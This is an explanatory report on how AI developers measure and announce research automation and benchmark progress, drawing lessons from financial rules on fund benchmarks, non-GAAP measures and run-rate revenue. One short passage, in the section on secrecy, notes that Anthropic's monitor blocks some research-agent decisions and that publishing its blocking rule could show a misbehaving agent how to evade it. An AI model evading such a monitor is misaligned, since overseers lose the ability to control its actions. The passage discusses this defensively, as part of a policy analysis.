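| R&D Automation Index | Share of research work that Claude leads, as rated by Anthropic's models | 26% in August |
| Informal Slack polls | How much faster staff feel they work with the best internal model | About 12 times in October |
| AECI trend in the Haiku 5.5 system card | Pace of benchmark progress relative to the earlier pace | 1.7 times |
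| AECI trend with newer unreleased models | The same | 1.9 times |
| AECI trend when the calculation includes all developers' models | The same | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which also gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even with unusual access, METR could not determine how much each company optimises for tests.

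The 95% interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the error as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale around 1.9, the true figure has a roughly 40% chance of being above 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

A claim that progress has accelerated uses the earlier pace as a comparator, and Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the AECI now rises by 19 points a year, Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points a year, but less than 1.6 times a baseline of 12.

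The verdict also depends on whether the threshold counts acceleration from every cause. Anthropic's August sentence was about how much faster AI was making its research, while the AECI also includes gains from other sources, such as new staff. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, short of doubling it. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless reads her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

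Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement by stating which causes count, which baseline applies and how confident it must be. When it was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its CB-1 threshold on known biological and chemical weapons, it treated the model as if it had. But its August statement on research speed gave the more reassuring reading of a figure close to the relevant threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has since promised a report on the company's speed of progress and its position under the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

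Other measures might depend less on a company's judgement of its own work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. Among other measures, they propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital. Accountants could check a spending figure more easily than an outsider could check whether Claude "led" a task, although spending on computers can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation.

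### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly gave the company until September 2026 to build an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and until March 2028 to build a more capable researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A post on a productivity website, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), adds that OpenAI planned for the intern to use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

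By March 2026, the goal also included a task length. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including tasks that a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish.

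The task length stayed the same, but "under human direction" had replaced "autonomous". This may not be a real change, since human interns also work under direction, and the earlier word may have been a journalist's. OpenAI's September post omits the number of GPUs. The word "including" also makes the definition easy to meet, because a system that completed only a few tasks of that length would satisfy it.

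Much of the evidence in the post measures how much AI is used. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers also ran more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown considerably as well.

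OpenAI's evidence on success is more relevant. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. For example, if agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks and half of those successes needed help, they would complete only 30% alone. The intervention rate does not refute OpenAI's claim, because an intervention could range from a brief clarification to a rescue, and the definition allows human direction. But a task of three working days is three to six times as long as those in this group, and OpenAI says that the need for steering rises with complexity.

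The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 67%, although the true rate could be between 40% and 80%. The reported rate could also rise because researchers have learned which tasks to give an agent, even if the agents have not improved.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while OpenAI describes its success rates as generally increasing. Small changes in noisy data could support both descriptions. OpenAI's chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions. At a success rate of 60%, a point with 50 sessions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so its 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Points with many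 more sessions would be far more reliable, so readers need to know how many sessions each point includes to judge between the two descriptions.

### What the companies fixed in advance

OpenAI named its goal and set the deadline eleven months in advance, and set the task length at least six months in advance. That deserves some credit, because a missed deadline would have been visible. But the reports of the original goal mention no set of tasks, required success rate or limit on human help, and the September announcement doesn't give a pass mark either. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

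OpenAI could have made its goal for the intern checkable by promising, for example, that the system would complete, without help, at least half of 100 tasks lasting two to four days, as judged by graders who did not know whether a person or a machine had done the work. It still has time to set a similar test for the automated researcher planned for March 2028. So far, it has described that researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, which the intern arguably already does on a small scale.

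Anthropic named a factor of two for acceleration in August, before the September and November estimates, but that figure means little until the company also fixes the baseline and the method. The R&D Automation Index has no pass mark, and Anthropic introduced the scale together with its first results. This is reasonable for a prototype. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, and if it keeps the same rater and rules, later readings will be harder to arrange around a desired result.

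### Reasons for keeping targets private and for showing them

Companies cite competition more openly than any other reason for secrecy. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial interest in protecting its methods. Its safety argument can still be sound, since a rival that copies those methods would also speed up.

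A developer may also want to keep its test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. That is a good reason to hide the questions, but the developer can still publish the pass mark, just as an exam board can tell students they need 50% without showing them the exam paper.

Security justifies withholding some details. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of its research agents' decisions in August, according to Mint. That rate is of almost no use to an attacker, but publishing the rule for blocking could show an attacker, or a misbehaving agent, how to avoid being blocked.

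Private targets can also be more ambitious. A company that has to explain every missed target in public may set ones it is sure to reach, as can happen with the profit forecasts that listed companies give investors.

The main problem with keeping targets secret is that outsiders cannot see when a developer misses one. If a developer sets ten private targets, meets five and announces only those five, it appears to the public to have met every target. A developer can also redefine a private target after seeing the results, and outsiders cannot object because they do not know about the change. Mediafax reports that Anthropic itself has argued for doing everything possible to minimise the gap between what leading AI companies know and what the public knows.

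That gap matters more when AI helps to build its successor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. Brinsa points out that such models can already be helping with research while the public record covers only earlier generations, leaving outsiders less time to respond.

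Letting an outside evaluator see the private evidence partly solves the problem. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where redactions affected those conclusions. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, METR's team was not unanimous, and METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check.

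His reasons for withholding information are strongest for the evidence on what causes the speed-up. They are much weaker for the wording of the threshold, the baseline and the company's central estimate, because a rival could learn little from these about how to train a better model. Anthropic could have published "just below two, and possibly above it" in August without revealing any research methods.

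## Financial rules on choosing and keeping a comparator

Fund managers also choose much of the evidence by which investors judge them. A manager usually compares a fund's return with that of an index, which tracks the combined return of a list of shares or bonds. An index used this way is called a fund benchmark, and a manager can look skilled by picking one that is easy to beat.

Suppose a fund earns 8% in a year when index A returns 10% and index B returns 6%. The manager can truthfully claim to have beaten B by two percentage points, although investors would have earned two points more by holding A. At these rates, $10,000 would grow over ten years to about $21,600 in the fund, $25,900 in A and $17,900 in B. The fair comparison depends on what the fund buys. If it owns the kind of shares that A tracks, its lead over B is weak evidence of the manager's skill.

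Even indexes of the same kind of share can have quite different returns. According to Advisor Perspectives (2021), the Russell 2000, an index of small American companies, returned 9.76% a year from January 1994 to June 2021, while three other small-company indexes returned between 11.2% and 11.7%. A small-company fund that earned 10.5% a year would have beaten the Russell 2000 and trailed the other three. The Russell 2000 returned less partly because traders buy and sell shares ahead of changes to its list of companies. Its lower return makes it easier for a fund to beat, though a poor choice for a fund to copy.

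### What the rules require

Form N-1A, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out what mutual funds must tell investors in their prospectuses. The SEC's marketing rule covers advertisements by investment advisers. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are voluntary standards from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced rules on fund benchmarks in 2019.

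| Rules | What the firm must show | Periods | When the comparator changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form N-1A | The fund's returns beside those of a broad market index | 1, 5 and 10 years | Explain the change and show both indexes for one year |
| SEC marketing rule | Returns after fees wherever it shows returns before fees; no index required | 1, 5 and 10 years, except for private funds | No specific rule |
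| GIPS | The returns of an appropriate fund benchmark, or the reason for having none | Every year in the report, plus any other period for which the firm gives its own returns | Disclose the date and nature of the change, and normally keep the old index for earlier years |
| FCA rules | Why the fund uses its index, or how to judge the fund without one | The same periods as the fund's own past performance | Keep the same comparator in later communications unless the prospectus changes |

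Form N-1A is the only one of the four that requires every fund to use a broad index. The SEC requires the comparison in the prospectus, and its guide to shareholder reports describes a second one, a graph of $10,000 invested in the fund and in the index over ten years. The SEC (2022) tightened the definition, so the index must now represent an overall stock or bond market. SEC staff explain in *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) that a healthcare fund cannot use a healthcare index as its broad index. An emerging-markets index can qualify for a fund that invests in those markets. Any fund may add a narrower index as a second comparator.

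The Investment Company Institute, or ICI (2022), which represents funds, objects to this definition in a letter to the SEC, comparing it to judging an Olympic sprinter against a decathlete. The objection has some merit. If energy shares lose 10%, an energy fund loses 5% and the whole market gains 8%, the fund trails the market by 13 percentage points even though its manager chose energy shares well. But someone deciding whether to own an energy fund at all needs the market figure too. ICI also reports that people in an SEC staff survey overwhelmingly preferred a graph with both a broad and a narrow index.

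Showing both indexes increases funds' costs. ICI's *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right—and What They Miss* reports a 2025 survey of fund companies, more than 90% of which had adopted new broad indexes just to comply. Over 2,000 funds were affected, and they now pay more in licence fees because they kept their old indexes as well. ICI thinks the extra index confuses investors, but it surveyed companies, so its results are better evidence about costs than about confusion.

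The FCA instead lets a fund omit an index if the manager explains how investors should judge the fund. The FCA's *Asset Management Market Study* (2019) distinguishes a target, which the fund tries to match or beat, from a constraint, which limits what the manager may buy, and a comparator, which the manager only invites investors to use. A fund that publishes past returns must show them against every target and constraint in its prospectus, and may not show them against an index not listed there.

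Some firms told the FCA that a fund investing in many kinds of asset often has no suitable index, and that investors could pick their own. The FCA accepted the first point but kept the duty to explain. Others wanted to choose which of several indexes to show, arguing that too many would confuse people. The FCA refused because this would have allowed selective disclosure.

GIPS also allows a firm to have no fund benchmark if it explains why. The CFA Institute's *Guidance Statement on Benchmarks for Firms* (2023) lists the qualities of a good benchmark, including that the firm chooses it before the period it measures and that an investor could hold it instead of paying a manager. A firm that uses a well-known index need only name it, but a firm that builds its own benchmark must disclose the components, their weights and the method of calculation.

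### Comparing like with like

A suitable index can still give a misleading comparison if its return and the adviser's are calculated differently. Suppose an adviser earns 8% before fees, charges 1.5% and compares itself with an index that returned 7%. The adviser appears to beat the index by one percentage point, but clients receive about 6.5% and would have done better with the index if they could have held it cheaply. The marketing rule therefore requires an adviser who shows the return before fees to show the return after fees as prominently. The fixed periods of one, five and ten years prevent the adviser from choosing a start date just after a bad year.

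GIPS applies the same principle to the index. A firm may not deduct fees from the index's return while showing its own return before fees. The CFA Institute's guidance bans this comparison instead of requiring a footnote, on the grounds that the figures would mislead even with disclosure.

Advisers can also advertise their best investments and leave out the rest. The marketing rule's term for the results of a selected part of a portfolio is "extracted performance" (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Staff Issues New Marketing Rule FAQs*). According to the law firm DWT (2025), the rule's plain wording requires an adviser who shows an extract's gross return to show its net return too. This can be awkward because clients usually pay fees on the whole portfolio, so the adviser has to decide how much of those fees to allocate to one investment.

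On 19 March 2025, SEC staff reversed their earlier guidance and relaxed this requirement, as the law firm Vedder Price notes. An adviser can now show an extract's gross return without its net return if it also shows the gross and net returns of the whole portfolio. The whole-portfolio returns must be at least as prominent as the extract's, cover the same period and be easy to compare with it, according to an article on Mondaq. Staff made a similar exemption for figures such as yield and volatility, but it does not cover total return (Davis Polk, 2025).

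The new guidance seems reasonable. An investor who sees that three investments gained 40% while the whole portfolio gained 6% after fees learns more than one who sees only the three investments' gains, whether before or after fees. The guidance does not remove the incentive to pick the best three, but it lets the investor see how unrepresentative those three are.

### When the comparator changes

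Managers can also make their record look better by changing the index after the returns are known. Suppose the fund in the first example has earned 8% a year for ten years while its declared index, A, earned 10%. If it now switches to B, which earned 6%, Form N-1A requires it to explain the switch and show both indexes for one year. After that it can drop A and show a ten-year lead of two percentage points a year over B, even though it told investors throughout those ten years to judge it against A.

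The usual GIPS method prevents this. The firm uses B for future years and keeps A's returns for the past ten, so the record still shows the fund trailing by two points. The firm must disclose the change for as long as the report includes any returns from A, and it cannot label the combined record with B's name alone.

GIPS also allows a firm to replace the index for past years, for example because a better one has become available. The firm must disclose the change for at least a year, and for longer if it still matters for understanding the record. The guidance encourages, but does not require, the firm to keep showing the old index. It adds that changes made mainly to improve a firm's apparent performance "violate the spirit of the GIPS standards". That principle is harder to enforce than a disclosure requirement, because someone has to establish the firm's motive.

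Under the FCA's 2019 rules, a manager who compares a fund with an index in one advertisement must use the same index in later ones. This duty lasts for twelve months after a one-off communication, or for as long as a lasting one remains public and unrevised. The duty ends if the manager removes the index from the prospectus, and the rules do not require the fund to show the old index beside the new one.

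ICI has asked the SEC to abolish even the one-year overlap, because a fund may have to pay two index providers. It suggests the fund could instead state whether the new index has performed materially worse than the old one, without naming the old one. Such a statement would be cheap and would warn investors about the most suspicious changes, but investors would not learn how much easier the new comparison was.

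### Whether the rules work

Investors respond to a fund's declared benchmark even when it is a poor match. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of actively managed US share funds named an index that did not match the size or type of company they bought. A fund that beat its declared index attracted more money afterwards, even after Sensoy accounted for measures that better reflected its style. He concludes that the mismatches are consistent with funds trying to attract money, although the data cannot show what each manager intended.

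A later study found that the share of funds with mismatched benchmarks fell from 34.2% to 27.2% between 2008 and 2020, and that the share of fund assets in such funds fell from 45.4% to 27.8% (Alpha Architect, 2024). Existing specialised funds drove the decline by switching to indexes that matched their style. The study attributes the decline to better-informed investors, oversight by institutions and competition between funds. Some changes of index therefore correct a bad comparison, and a rule that banned all changes would prevent those corrections.

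Other benchmark changes look less innocent. *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* (2022), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the finance professors Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi, summarises their study of 2,870 funds from 2006 to 2018. The sample covered diversified US share funds and excluded index, sector and balanced funds, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Study Analyzes Mutual Fund Benchmarks and Performance* (2022). Of the funds studied, 1,050 (37%) changed their indexes at least once, and these funds averaged 2.27 changes each.

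The indexes that funds added had lower past returns than the ones they already used, by 0.83 percentage points over one year, 2.39 over five and 4.81 over ten. The five- and ten-year figures appear to be totals, so the advantage over those periods would be about half a point a year. That is small compared with the four-point gap in the invented example, but many funds lead or trail their index by little more than half a point.

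When Mullally and Rossi compared the added indexes with those that best matched each fund's actual investments, the gap was even larger. The added indexes were systematically easier to beat than the best-matching ones, which should not have happened if the funds had changed indexes simply to match their investments better.

Funds that had high fees, had poor results or were sold through brokers were more likely to make these changes. Over the next five years, funds that had changed index attracted $70 million more than funds that had not. The published version of the study, *Moving the Goalposts?* (2025), adds that the funds that changed index continued to underperform their peers. Other factors, such as an advertising campaign that began at the same time, could explain some of the extra money. But investors would not normally reward high fees and weak results, so the easier comparison probably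 helped.

The study is strong evidence against letting a disclosure disappear after a year. Mullally and Rossi propose that funds should compare past returns only with the indexes they named at the time, which is close to the usual GIPS method. Their data end in 2018, six years before funds had to comply with the SEC's stricter definition of a broad index, so the study cannot show whether that definition has reduced the problem.

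Company managers appear to choose flattering comparators too. Since 1992, the SEC has required listed companies to publish a graph comparing their shareholders' returns with a broad market index and with an industry index or a group of peers. Companies have considerable freedom in choosing the second comparator. *Self-serving behavior in managers' discretionary information disclosure decisions* (Lewellen, Park and Ro, 1996) found that the returns of the chosen industry and peer comparators were biased downwards, which made the companies' own shares look better. This choice of comparator is the nearest financial parallel to an AI developer choosing which rivals appear in its results table.

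A standard index doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Credit Where It's Not Due*, a study of active bond funds, found that they beat their declared indexes by 3% over 36 months. Many used the same standard index, the Bloomberg U.S. Aggregate, but the funds tended to hold riskier bonds than those in their indexes. Riskier bonds usually earn higher returns, and the difference in risk explained the entire lead. The funds underperformed more suitable indexes.

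None of these studies measures what would have happened without the rules. Norway is a rough contrast because it had no formal requirement to report a fund benchmark when *Mutual Fund Managers* (2017) examined funds there. The study found what it calls strong circumstantial evidence that managers picked indexes strategically. American managers also did this despite Form N-1A, but the studies use different methods, so comparing them cannot show whether the American rules reduced the practice.

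### Could an AI index serve as the broad comparator?

AI's closest equivalents to a broad market index are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Organisations other than the AI developers calculate both, combining results from many benchmarks. Form N-1A requires a fund's broad index to come from an administrator independent of the fund, unless the index is widely recognised and used. By that standard, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index would not qualify, and neither would the ten benchmarks that OpenAI helped to create and cited in its announcements in 2025.

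A broad index can show that a model's lead is narrower than a single benchmark suggests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a large lead on ARC-AGI-3 but not on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI published the index result voluntarily, so a requirement to report a broad index, like the one in Form N-1A, would have mattered more for a developer that preferred to omit it.

But an AI index can't serve as a comparator the way a stock index can. An investor could have bought the S&P 500 instead of the fund, so its return is itself the comparator. An AI index is an average of benchmark scores that provides a scale for comparing models, and a score of 61 means little until the reader knows what the alternatives score. The closest equivalent to the market's return would be the index score of the model a customer would otherwise use.

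Version changes also make AI indexes harder to use as a lasting comparator. Artificial Analysis sometimes replaces tests in its index. If an index is the plain average of ten tests, and its publisher replaces two on which a model scores 95% with two on which it scores 20%, the model's index score falls by 15 points although the model is unchanged. There can be good reasons to replace a test, as there were with SWE-bench Pro. But a developer that compares its new score with a rival's score from an older version could appear far ahead or far behind only because the tests changed.

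Changing a stock index causes less trouble than changing an AI index because it leaves past results intact. When a company joins the S&P 500 this year, the index's return for 2019 stays the same. An old AI model has no score on a new version of an AI index until someone runs it on the new tests, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

The Epoch index avoids part of this problem by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In simplified form, a model with ability C should score 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D. The expected score is 50% when C equals D and rises towards 100% as C increases. Epoch can therefore compare models tested on partly different benchmarks, and can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale.

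The drawback is that new results can change old scores. If several new models do unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, the estimate of its difficulty rises, and so does the estimated ability of an older model that did well on it. The choice of models also matters, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was lower when the calculation included all developers' models. A three-point lead at launch could shrink or grow in a later edition without either model changing. Developers would have to cite the edition and date, and a regulator would need saved copies of old editions to check their claims.

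Saturation weakens both indexes because a benchmark score, unlike a stock index, has a maximum. In the formula above, a one-point error changes the estimate of ability by about 0.04 when the score is near 50%, but by about 0.34 when it is near 97%. When most of the tests in an index are close to saturation, small errors can change which model appears stronger. Adding harder tests helps, as long as people can write them quickly enough.

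Making an index compulsory could also make it less reliable. A developer that tunes a model for the tests in an AI index may raise its score without improving the model as much at other work, whereas a fund that copies the S&P 500 does earn its investors roughly the index's return. A developer could also do well on an AI index by using far more computing power per question, much as the bond funds beat a standard index by taking more risk. To notice this, a reader would need to know how much computing power was used for each score.

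Either index could still be a useful second comparator for general-purpose language models if developers state the version and use the same one for every model. The Artificial Analysis index is easier to read in a single announcement, while the Epoch index is better for comparisons over several years. Neither can serve as the broad comparator for a safety claim, because a high score shows that a model is capable but not how often it misbehaves or whether its safeguards work. Both would also be poor comparators for specialised models such as speech recognisers, for the reason ICI gives about sprinters and decathletes.

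### Rules that need no common index

Most of the financial rules could apply to AI without any agreement on a single index.

| Financial rule | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Explain the choice of index, or how to judge the fund without one | Explain why the announcement includes these comparators, or why it has none |
| Show net returns beside gross ones | Show the score on a standard harness beside the score on the developer's own |
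| Show the whole portfolio beside an extract | Show the full benchmark beside any subset of its tasks |
| Use fixed periods | Report fixed settings, such as one attempt at low, medium and high reasoning effort |
| Never set gross returns against a net index | Never set two models' scores side by side if only one had the better harness |
| Show the old index beside the new one | Report the old benchmark or test conditions beside the new ones for a time |

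Some of these rules would have improved claims developers have already made. ARC Prize published Astra's scores on both harnesses, much as an adviser shows net returns beside gross ones, but OpenAI's announcement compared the higher score with other models' scores on the standard harness. The GIPS ban on mixing gross and net figures suggests that a footnote would not have fixed that comparison. OpenAI needed either to use the lower score or to find scores that the other models achieved with comparable memory features.

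The rule on extracts would be easy to apply to OpenAI's results from 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a developer cannot run the missing tasks, it can publish the lowest and highest possible scores on the full set, counting the missing tasks first as all failed and then as all passed. This requires no further testing and stops readers from comparing the partial score directly with a rival's score on all 500.

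The duty to explain takes just as little effort to meet and would help with safety claims, where there is no common index. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on tests of biological and chemical knowledge. Under a rule like the FCA's, it would have had to explain that choice, and readers might have asked why it had left out human experts. The explanation could still be vague. The FCA requires only a short one, and its policy statement does not show whether investors read these explanations.

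Rules on changing the comparator would cost AI developers more to follow than they cost funds. A fund can look up the old index's return, though it may need to pay for a licence. A developer has to run its new model on the old test, and one run of SWE-bench Verified under the old conditions takes 500 attempts at software problems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, and at that pace a one-year overlap would cover about six models. Reporting both sets of results for one release would be enough to connect the old record with the new one.

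The overlap makes less sense when a benchmark turns out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did. A score on broken tasks may measure nothing useful, whereas an index with low returns still accurately records what its shares earned. In the closest financial case, GIPS lets a firm replace the index for past years when a better one exists, as long as the firm explains and dates the change. A developer could similarly rescore its older models on only the sound tasks.

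A more basic difference between funds and AI developers is when they choose their comparators. A fund names its index before it knows next year's returns, so even an opportunistic choice can turn out badly for the manager. A developer already has all the scores when it writes its release announcement, and it can choose new benchmarks each time. A rule that copied the FCA's requirement to keep the same comparator would therefore not improve the first announcement. It would help only from the next model onward, when the developer would have to report the same benchmarks whatever the results.

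Such a rule would change current practice considerably. Many of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in 2025 announcements appeared in only one release. Some of these probably reappeared in 2026, and others may have become saturated or been used for models with no successor. Finance has a similar problem, even though US funds must name an index. Robertson's *Passive in Name Only* found that the overwhelming majority of indexes in its sample were the primary benchmark of only one fund. If developers had to keep their benchmarks, readers could follow one company's progress but might still find it hard to compare that company with another.

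## Financial rules on company-defined measures and internal targets

A fund manager who picks a flattering index must still calculate the fund's return in a standard way. Company executives have more freedom because they can also invent the measure. One company's "adjusted profit" may leave out the cost of paying staff in shares, and another's may also leave out redundancy payments. An AI developer has similar freedom when it writes its own test or builds its own harness.

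### What a company must show beside its own figure

Two SEC rules have governed non-GAAP measures since 2003. Regulation G covers almost everything a listed company tells the public, including on earnings calls, websites and social media. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K adds stricter duties for documents filed with the SEC, as the law firm Cooley explains, and some of these duties also apply to earnings releases.

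Suppose a company makes an operating loss of $100 million under GAAP. Its costs include $150 million of shares given to staff and $40 million for settling a lawsuit. The company leaves out both costs and reports an adjusted operating profit of $90 million in a filing.

| Requirement | What the company must publish | Which rule requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest GAAP measure | The operating loss of $100 million | Both |
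| Reconciliation | −100 + 150 + 40 = 90 | Both |
| Equal or greater prominence | The loss at least as prominently as the adjusted profit | Item 10(e) |
| Reason for use | Why managers think the adjusted profit is useful to investors | Item 10(e) |

A company can't always choose which GAAP figure is "nearest". The SEC requires companies to reconcile EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) to net income, even though it looks similar to operating profit. Free Writings' *Understanding the Requirements Related to the Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, a legal guide, explains that EBITDA adjusts for items that operating profit doesn't include.

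The SEC's *Part 244 — Regulation G* (2003) requires a reconciliation "by schedule or other clearly understandable method". Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* reproduces a comment in which SEC staff told a company to start the reconciliation from the GAAP figure rather than its own.

The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) explains how staff apply the prominence rule. They object if a company puts its own figure before the GAAP figure, prints it in bolder type, or charts it without charting the GAAP figure. They also object if a company calls its own figure a "record performance" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently. In 2018, the SEC fined a company $100,000 for putting adjusted figures in its headlines and highlights, even though the GAAP figures appeared further down in the same releases.

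A company must also state any other material purposes for which its managers use the measure. But SEC staff confirm that managers need not use it at all. A company may therefore promote a measure that its managers don't use to run the business, as long as it reconciles that measure to GAAP.

Some measures can be misleading even with disclosure. Staff consider it potentially misleading to leave out normal cash operating costs, even if they occur only occasionally. They also expect companies to treat gains and losses alike. If the company in the example had also made a one-off gain of $60 million from selling a patent, removing the lawsuit cost but keeping the gain would be misleading. With both removed, its adjusted profit would be $30 million instead of $90 million.

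A company that changes its adjustments has to explain why, and may have to recalculate earlier figures. It also needs a consistent way of deciding which costs belong in each category. Cooley describes how DXC Technology, which had no formal policy for this, wrongly classified tens of millions of dollars of expenses as merger and reorganisation costs. This raised its non-GAAP income, and DXC paid an $8 million penalty in 2023.

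Anthropic's prospectus shows how much adjustments can change a result. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a GAAP operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, but adjusted operating income of $2,463 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the loss was mainly due to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The net adjustment of $3,030 million is less than the computing cost alone, so Anthropic cannot have excluded all of that cost unless other adjustments offset part of it. Readers need the reconciliation to see which costs Anthropic excluded.

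### Metrics outside Regulation G

Some company figures, such as subscriber numbers, have no GAAP equivalent and fall outside both rules. In February 2020, the SEC issued guidance on key performance indicators, the metrics that managers use to run a business. According to the Center for Audit Quality, a body that represents American audit firms, a company should consider whether investors need these metrics to evaluate its performance. If it publishes one, the SEC generally expects it to explain how it calculates the metric, why it is useful and how managers use it. The company should also consider disclosing any assumptions if leaving them out would make the figure misleading.

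The guidance also asks companies to consider explaining changes in method and their effects. Suppose a company reports 100 million active users, defined as people who logged in during the past month. If it starts counting everyone who logged in during the past three months, it might report 130 million without gaining any users. Investors can spot this only if the company publishes both definitions, or the new figure calculated under the old definition.

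Companies in many countries outside the United States follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) instead of US GAAP. A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. It covers "management-defined performance measures", which are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications to give managers' view of its overall financial performance. Adjusted operating profit would normally count unless the standards already define it.

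Under IFRS 18, a company must list these measures in a single note to its accounts. For each one, it must explain the calculation and why it uses the measure, reconcile the measure to the nearest standard subtotal or total, and show the tax effect of each adjustment. A company that changes, adds or drops a measure must explain why and normally restate the previous year's figures.

IFRS 18 brings these measures into the audited accounts, whereas Item 10(e) bans non-GAAP measures from the financial statements and their notes. The American ban prevents readers from mistaking a company's own figure for a standard one, but the IFRS approach gives auditors a direct duty to check that figure. IFRS 18 is narrower in other ways, as it excludes measures of revenue alone and measures that appear only in speeches or social media posts. It would therefore not cover the figure that attracted most attention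 before Anthropic's share sale.

### How run-rate revenue departs from reported revenue

Run-rate revenue is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their recent pace. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic's prospectus defines it as usage fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly one year.

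Suppose a company's customers pay usage fees of $10 million a day in July, $13 million a day in August and $16 million a day in September. Subscriptions bring in $100 million, $110 million and $120 million in those months. If the company records all these payments as revenue when customers make them, revenue for the quarter is $1,523 million. In October, usage fees rise to $19 million a day and subscriptions to $130 million. The table shows the steps from the quarter's revenue to the run rate.

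| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue for July to September | 1,523 |
| The same revenue multiplied by four | 6,092 |
| Use September's pace for usage fees | +1,052 |
| Use September's pace for subscriptions | +120 |
| **Run rate on 30 September** | **7,264** |
| Growth in usage fees in October | +1,092 |
| Growth in subscriptions in October | +120 |
| **Run rate on 31 October** | **8,476** |

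The run rate on 30 September is 19% higher than the annualised quarter because it leaves out the slower sales of July and August. If the company waits another month, it can announce a figure 39% higher than the annualised quarter. Growth accounts for nearly all of the difference, because if sales had held steady at September's pace all quarter, the two methods would have given almost the same result, $7,264 million and $7,328 million.

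Anthropic's actual figures follow the same pattern. Its third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million annualises to about $67.8 billion. Ehsan puts the run rate at about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October. About $10 billion of the $13.2 billion gap between the annualised quarter and the October run rate therefore comes from measuring a month later, and only about $3 billion comes from the formula.

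Anthropic's October run rate is 2.3 times the revenue it earned in the twelve months to September 2026, which was about $35.3 billion. That total comes from combining the quarterly figures with those in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which gives revenue of $4,585 million for 2025 and $16,286 million for the first half of 2026.

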